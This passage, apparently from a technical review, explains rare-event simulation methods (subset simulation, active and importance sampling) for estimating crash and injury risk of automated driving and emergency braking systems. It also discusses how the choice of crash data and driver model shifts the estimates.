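For the Volvo crashes the formula gives a gain of about 2, which fits the earlier estimate that importance sampling would need 1.6 to 2.7 times as many runs as active sampling. The gain is larger for rarer crashes, but it levels off at $1/\sqrt{\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the crash probability predicted for harmless scenarios. If each of 100 trees votes "crash" or "no crash", the smallest probability above zero is 1%, and a prediction of 1% keeps the gain below ten. A minimum prediction of 0.01% would allow a gain of up to 100, but a crash the model has overlooked would come up less often, and each draw of it would count for more. This matters little when crashes are rare. With a crash share of 0.1% and a minimum of 0.01%, an overlooked crash would still come up 91% as often as under density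 sampling. With the Volvo share of 38.5%, it would come up only 2.6% as often, compared with 22% at a minimum of 1%.

The model also needs crashes to learn from. In a rear-end event, one run with the longest glance and the weakest braking usually shows whether a crash is possible. Engineers who test an automated vehicle seldom know such a worst case. If one scenario in a million ends in a crash, thousands of random runs will probably contain none. Methods for very rare crashes therefore train their models on near misses.

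### Reaching a rare crash in steps

Subset simulation calculates the probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities. It needs a simulator that measures how close each run came to a crash, such as the stopping margin in the rear-end example. In that example, 15% of drivers stop with less than 20 metres to spare or do not stop in time. Of these, 40% hit the car ahead. A third of those who hit it would have needed at least 20 more metres of road, and a quarter of that third at least 60 more. Multiplying the four shares gives 0.15 × 0.4 × 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.005, which is the probability of the 5-second glance.

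In practice the analyst does not choose the thresholds beforehand. The method finds them as it goes:

1. Draw a set of scenarios at their natural frequency and simulate them.
2. Keep the tenth that came closest to a crash. The mildest result among them becomes the threshold.
3. Change each kept scenario slightly at random, favouring changes towards common scenarios, and accept the new version only if it also passes the threshold. Repeat until the set is full again.
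4. Return to step 2, and stop when at least a tenth of the set reaches the event of interest.

An event with a probability of one in a million takes six sets, or 60,000 runs if each set has 10,000. Plain random simulation would produce an average of 0.06 such events in 60,000 runs.

Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, applied subset simulation to injury risk. They work at Zenseact, which supplied the AEB system for the Volvo comparison. Their test vehicle had emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance. The scenarios were cut-ins modelled on 12,443 recorded ones. Each had 15 parameters: six for the other car's forward movement, six for its sideways movement, the duration, and the test vehicle's starting speed and position in the lane.

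The full system crashed so rarely that checking the result by plain simulation would have taken several billion runs. The researchers therefore tested a degraded version that could see only 30 metres ahead. They also sampled only from the group of cut-ins with the most failures, so the results are not injury rates for cut-ins in general.

To steer the search towards severe crashes, they added the share of its braking capacity that the vehicle needed to avoid the crash, capped at 100%, to the impact speed. The search continued until a tenth of the scenarios in a set had impact speeds above 94 km/h, a speed at which the risk of a critical injury is about 40%. Milder crashes also cause some injuries, so they used every set in the estimate. For each set, they averaged the injury risk of the scenarios that did not pass on to the next set and multiplied it by the share of traffic those scenarios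 represent, then added up the results.

| | Subset simulation (average of 36 repetitions) | Plain random simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or worse injury, per million cut-ins | 21 | 6.6 |
| Critical or worse injury, per million cut-ins | 2.2 | 0.53 |
| Runs | about 96,000 per repetition | 193 million |

Subset simulation used 2,000 times fewer runs than plain simulation, but its estimates were 3.2 and 4.2 times too high. Its 36 repetitions differed by only about 12%, so an analyst without the plain simulation for comparison would have seen no sign of the error. The plain simulation has a standard error of at most 10%.

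Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that the injury curves may explain the gap of 1.7 per million, since plain simulation never reached their upper end. None of its 193 million runs had a critical injury risk of 40% or more, so, with 95% confidence, such collisions occur fewer than 0.02 times per million cut-ins. Even if all of them caused critical injuries, they would account for about 1% of the gap.

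A likelier partial explanation is the sizes of the sets. Only about 6% of the first runs gave a usable measure of danger, so the researchers doubled the first set to 20,000 and kept 5% of it. Their printed formula assumes that 10% of every set is kept. If the program also used 10%, it would count everything after the first set double. Correcting this would still leave the estimates about 1.6 and 2.1 times too high.

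Some of the most severe "cut-ins" the search found began with the other car already in the test vehicle's lane, because the scenario model did not exclude that starting position. Rare-event methods are prone to this problem because they concentrate on scenarios whose fitted probabilities rest on the least data. Plain simulation gave an injury rate of one in 150,000 cut-ins, and an injury that rare depends on combinations of parameter values that 12,443 recordings probably do not contain.

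### Learning the plan when perception fails

An automated vehicle can also crash because it does not notice an obstacle. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) is an early demonstration of importance sampling with a learned sampling plan for such failures. In its test, two cars start 15 metres apart at 70 km/h, and the one ahead stops abruptly. The car behind brakes fully when its camera system detects an obstacle within 10 metres, and the test fails if the gap falls below 2 metres.

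Simulated camera images look too different from real ones to test a detector fairly, so the researchers replaced the detector with a model of its errors. They ran the real detector on photographs of traffic and trained a small neural network on 37,498 labelled obstacles to predict when the detector misses one. In the simulation, this network determines 20 times a second how likely the car is to detect the vehicle ahead, and the car crashes only after a long run of misses.

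The learning took ten rounds of 100 simulations. After each round, the program raised the probability of the misses that had led to the most dangerous runs. After the last round, it ran 100 more simulations to make the estimate. The researchers compared this method with plain simulation and with a simple plan set by hand.

| Method | Failures / runs used for the estimate | Estimated failure probability |
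|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 / 10,000 | 0 |
| Plan set by hand | 77 / 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Plan set by hand | 748 / 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned plan | 52 / 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The plan set by hand produced the most failures and by far the worst estimate. Nearly all its failures were sequences of misses that would almost never occur in traffic, so each added almost nothing to the estimate. With ten times as many runs, the estimate rose 18,000-fold but was still 29 orders of magnitude below the learned plan's. A good plan therefore has to draw the likely crashes, not just a high share of crashes, which is why the formula for active sampling contains the scenario weight as well as the predicted crash probability.

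The learned estimate has a standard error of about 76%, so only its order of magnitude is informative. The assumptions behind it matter far more than that error. The error model treats misses at successive moments as independent once the type, position and visibility of the car ahead are known. If glare hid the car for the whole approach in one encounter in a million, the failure probability would be at least one in a million, 200 million times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their labels leave out the time of day, the weather and reflections from the road.

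### From two parameters to hundreds

The form of active sampling that Imberg and colleagues tested predicts the outcome of every scenario on a complete list. The Volvo list had 44,220 entries, but a list for the 15 parameters of the cut-in study, with ten levels each, would have 10¹⁵.

An analyst could instead draw a long random list from the fitted distribution and run active sampling on that. Because the list is itself a sample, the estimate cannot be more accurate than one from simulating everything on it. The recorded driving segments that Sinha and colleagues used contained about 450 near-collisions, enough for an error of 5%. If one scenario in a million ended in a crash, the list would need 100 million entries for an error of 10%. Predicting 100 million outcomes takes much less computation than simulating them, but the program has to repeat the predictions after every model update.

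Whole traffic scenes have even more parameters. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, try to limit the number by describing every situation, from motorway merging to a pedestrian crossing, as at most three lanes with six other road users around the vehicle. Still, if the acceleration and sideways movement of each of the six can change every 0.2 seconds, a five-second scenario has 6 × 2 × 25 = 300 parameters, plus the starting positions and speeds.

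They also measured how computing time grows with the number of parameters. For one car following another in a single lane, they calculated the exact share of scenarios in which the time to collision falls to one second or less. This took 0.08 seconds with four parameters and 36 minutes with eight. Random sampling with up to a million scenarios took 10 and 18 seconds for the same two cases, stayed within about 1% of the exact answer, and needed only 47 seconds with 28 parameters. Random sampling worked because between 4% and 17% of scenarios were dangerous, so the samples contained many dangerous ones.

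The share was so large because Zhou and colleagues count all scenarios equally, however rare they are in traffic. This requires no driving data, but the result is not a crash rate and cannot be used to measure the benefit of a safety system. They argue that it still ranks highly automated vehicles correctly, provided that the scenarios in which only one of two vehicles fails are about equally probable. Otherwise the ranking can be wrong. In the five-scenario example, if one vehicle crashes only after the 2-second glance and another only after the 3-second and 5-second glances, the first vehicle has fewer crashes in the equal count, one against two. In traffic it would crash twice as often, with a probability of 4% against 2%.

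In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) discussed research on testing automated driving with 21 practitioners at a large automotive company. The practitioners already used subset simulation and similar techniques, and they too named the large number of parameters as a key limitation. Their tools also restricted them, because many of their scenarios were recordings that they could not freely modify. Active sampling needs a simulator that can run whichever scenario the plan selects.

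Five of the practitioners rated twelve open questions for importance and urgency on a scale of one to five. How to handle the infinite number of scenarios scored 3.2, and how to establish that a simulation is credible scored 4.2. Five people at one company are a small sample, but the evidence on crash data and driver models supports their ranking.

### How much the crash data change the answer

With 2,000 pairs of runs, active sampling estimated the crash avoidance rate to within about 1 percentage point, and density sampling to within about 1.4. These errors are measured against the result of simulating all 44,220 scenarios, so they don't include any error in how well the full set of simulations represents real traffic.

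One reason is that 44 crashes is a small sample, and another 44 from the same roads would give a different average. If the avoidance rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across events, the average over 44 events has a standard error of 20/√44, or about 3 points. Only more recorded crashes can reduce this error, and halving it takes four times as many.

The choice of data source can matter more. Olleja and colleagues tested two AEB designs on rear-end crashes from three sources. The first was a German database of reconstructed motorway crashes. The other two were American near-crashes and everyday German motorway driving filmed by drones. They turned both into crashes by assuming that the following driver never reacted, as if asleep. One AEB design braked as soon as full braking was needed to prevent the crash. The other waited until the driver could no longer comfortably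 steer around the car ahead, to interrupt drivers less often.

| Source of the crashes | Number | Avoided by the early AEB | Avoided by the waiting AEB | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German crashes | 134 | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| American near-crashes | 131 | 91% | 85% | 6 points |
| Everyday German driving | 378 | 97% | 89% | 8 points |

For the early AEB, the estimate varies by 13 points depending on the source of the crashes. With so few cases, the 7-point difference between the first two sources could be due to chance, and Olleja and colleagues describe the two results as similar. The difference between the German crashes and everyday driving is too large to be due to chance.

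Closing speeds explain much of this. At the start of the critical phase, the closing speed was at most 10 km/h in 13% of the German crashes, 75% of the near-crashes and 89% of the everyday cases. In many real crashes the following car catches up at high speed with one that is slow or stationary, which seldom happens in ordinary traffic. Olleja and colleagues conclude that crashes generated from small amounts of everyday driving are of little use for assessing safety systems, and that those generated from near-crashes can at best complement real ones.

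Crash databases have the opposite bias. The German one includes only crashes with a suspected injury, an American one includes only crashes in which at least one car was towed, and Volvo's also leaves out mild crashes. Wu (2026) explains in the Chalmers doctoral thesis *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios* that scenarios from everyday driving tend to make a system look too effective, while those from crash databases can overstate the remaining risk. The true avoidance rate over all rear-end crashes may therefore lie between the rates in the first and last rows of the table.

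Wu combined and reweighted several sources to represent rear-end crashes of every severity in the United States, then tested whether 866 German crashes matched the result closely enough for practical purposes. The test compared the change of speed in the impact, the time at which the crash became unavoidable, and the hardest braking of each car. It showed a close enough match only for the braking of the car ahead. An ordinary significance test would have been misleading on two of these four measures. It found a significant difference in the braking of the car ahead, although the difference was too small to matter, and no significant difference in the change of speed, although the data could not show that the two sets were close enough.

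Computer-generated crashes can have similar faults. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing generators with real crashes. Real drivers brake harder and harder as the impact approaches, but the other cars in the generated crashes mostly kept accelerating towards the test vehicle. The paper's own generator comes closer to real braking and to the real mix of crash types. An assessment of average benefit would still need a probability for each scenario.

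### How much the driver model changes the answer

Even with good crash data, the result depends on how the simulated driver behaves, and the five-scenario example shows how strongly. Suppose AEB also prevents the 23 km/h crash that remains when the driver brakes at 6 m/s² after a 3-second glance.

| Assumed driver | Share of scenarios that crash without AEB | Crashes avoided | Mean speed reduction (km/h) |
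|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 3.7 m/s² | 6% | 67% | 25 |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² | 2% | 75% | 30 |
| Never reacts | 100% | 0% | 50 |

The stronger braking changes the avoidance rate by 8 points and the speed reduction by 5 km/h, and both braking levels are within the range that the Volvo studies used. With the sleeping driver, AEB prevents no crashes but reduces the speed of every crash by 50 km/h. The numbers are invented, but they show why a result from one driver model may not apply to another.

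Even driver models written into regulations can be wrong. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains two models of a competent and careful human driver as benchmarks for automated systems. Olleja applied both to near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One generally reacted later than the human drivers had, and the other reacted much earlier. A benchmark driver that reacts too late crashes too often, which makes any system compared with it look better.

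The total error is the square root of the summed squares of the sampling and model errors. If errors in the crash data or the driver model shift the avoidance rate by 7 points, the total error is $\sqrt{7^2 + 1^2}$, or 7.07 points, with active sampling and $\sqrt{7^2 + 1.4^2}$, or 7.14 points, with density sampling. Active sampling therefore reduces the total error by about 1%.

Model error matters less when engineers compare two versions of the same system, because both versions meet the same drivers in the same crashes. The early AEB did better than the waiting one on all three data sources, and the difference varied by only 3 points, while the avoidance rate varied by 13. Precise sampling is more useful in such comparisons, especially if both versions run on the same drawn scenarios. For example, a new version might prevent every crash the old one did and an extra 5% of crashes. With 2,000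 density draws from the Volvo scenarios, the standard error of the difference is then 0.8 points if the two versions share the draws and 2.0 points if each has its own.

The shared errors do not always cancel. Olleja and colleagues warn that results can mislead when two designs respond differently to following a car and to catching up with one, because the data sources contain these situations in different proportions. The waiting AEB left 1.5 times as many crashes as the early one in the German crash data, but 3.7 times as many in the everyday driving data. The benefit estimate did not include the waiting AEB's advantage, which was that it intervened in about 25 instead of 28 of the 131 near-crashes that the drivers had resolved themselves.
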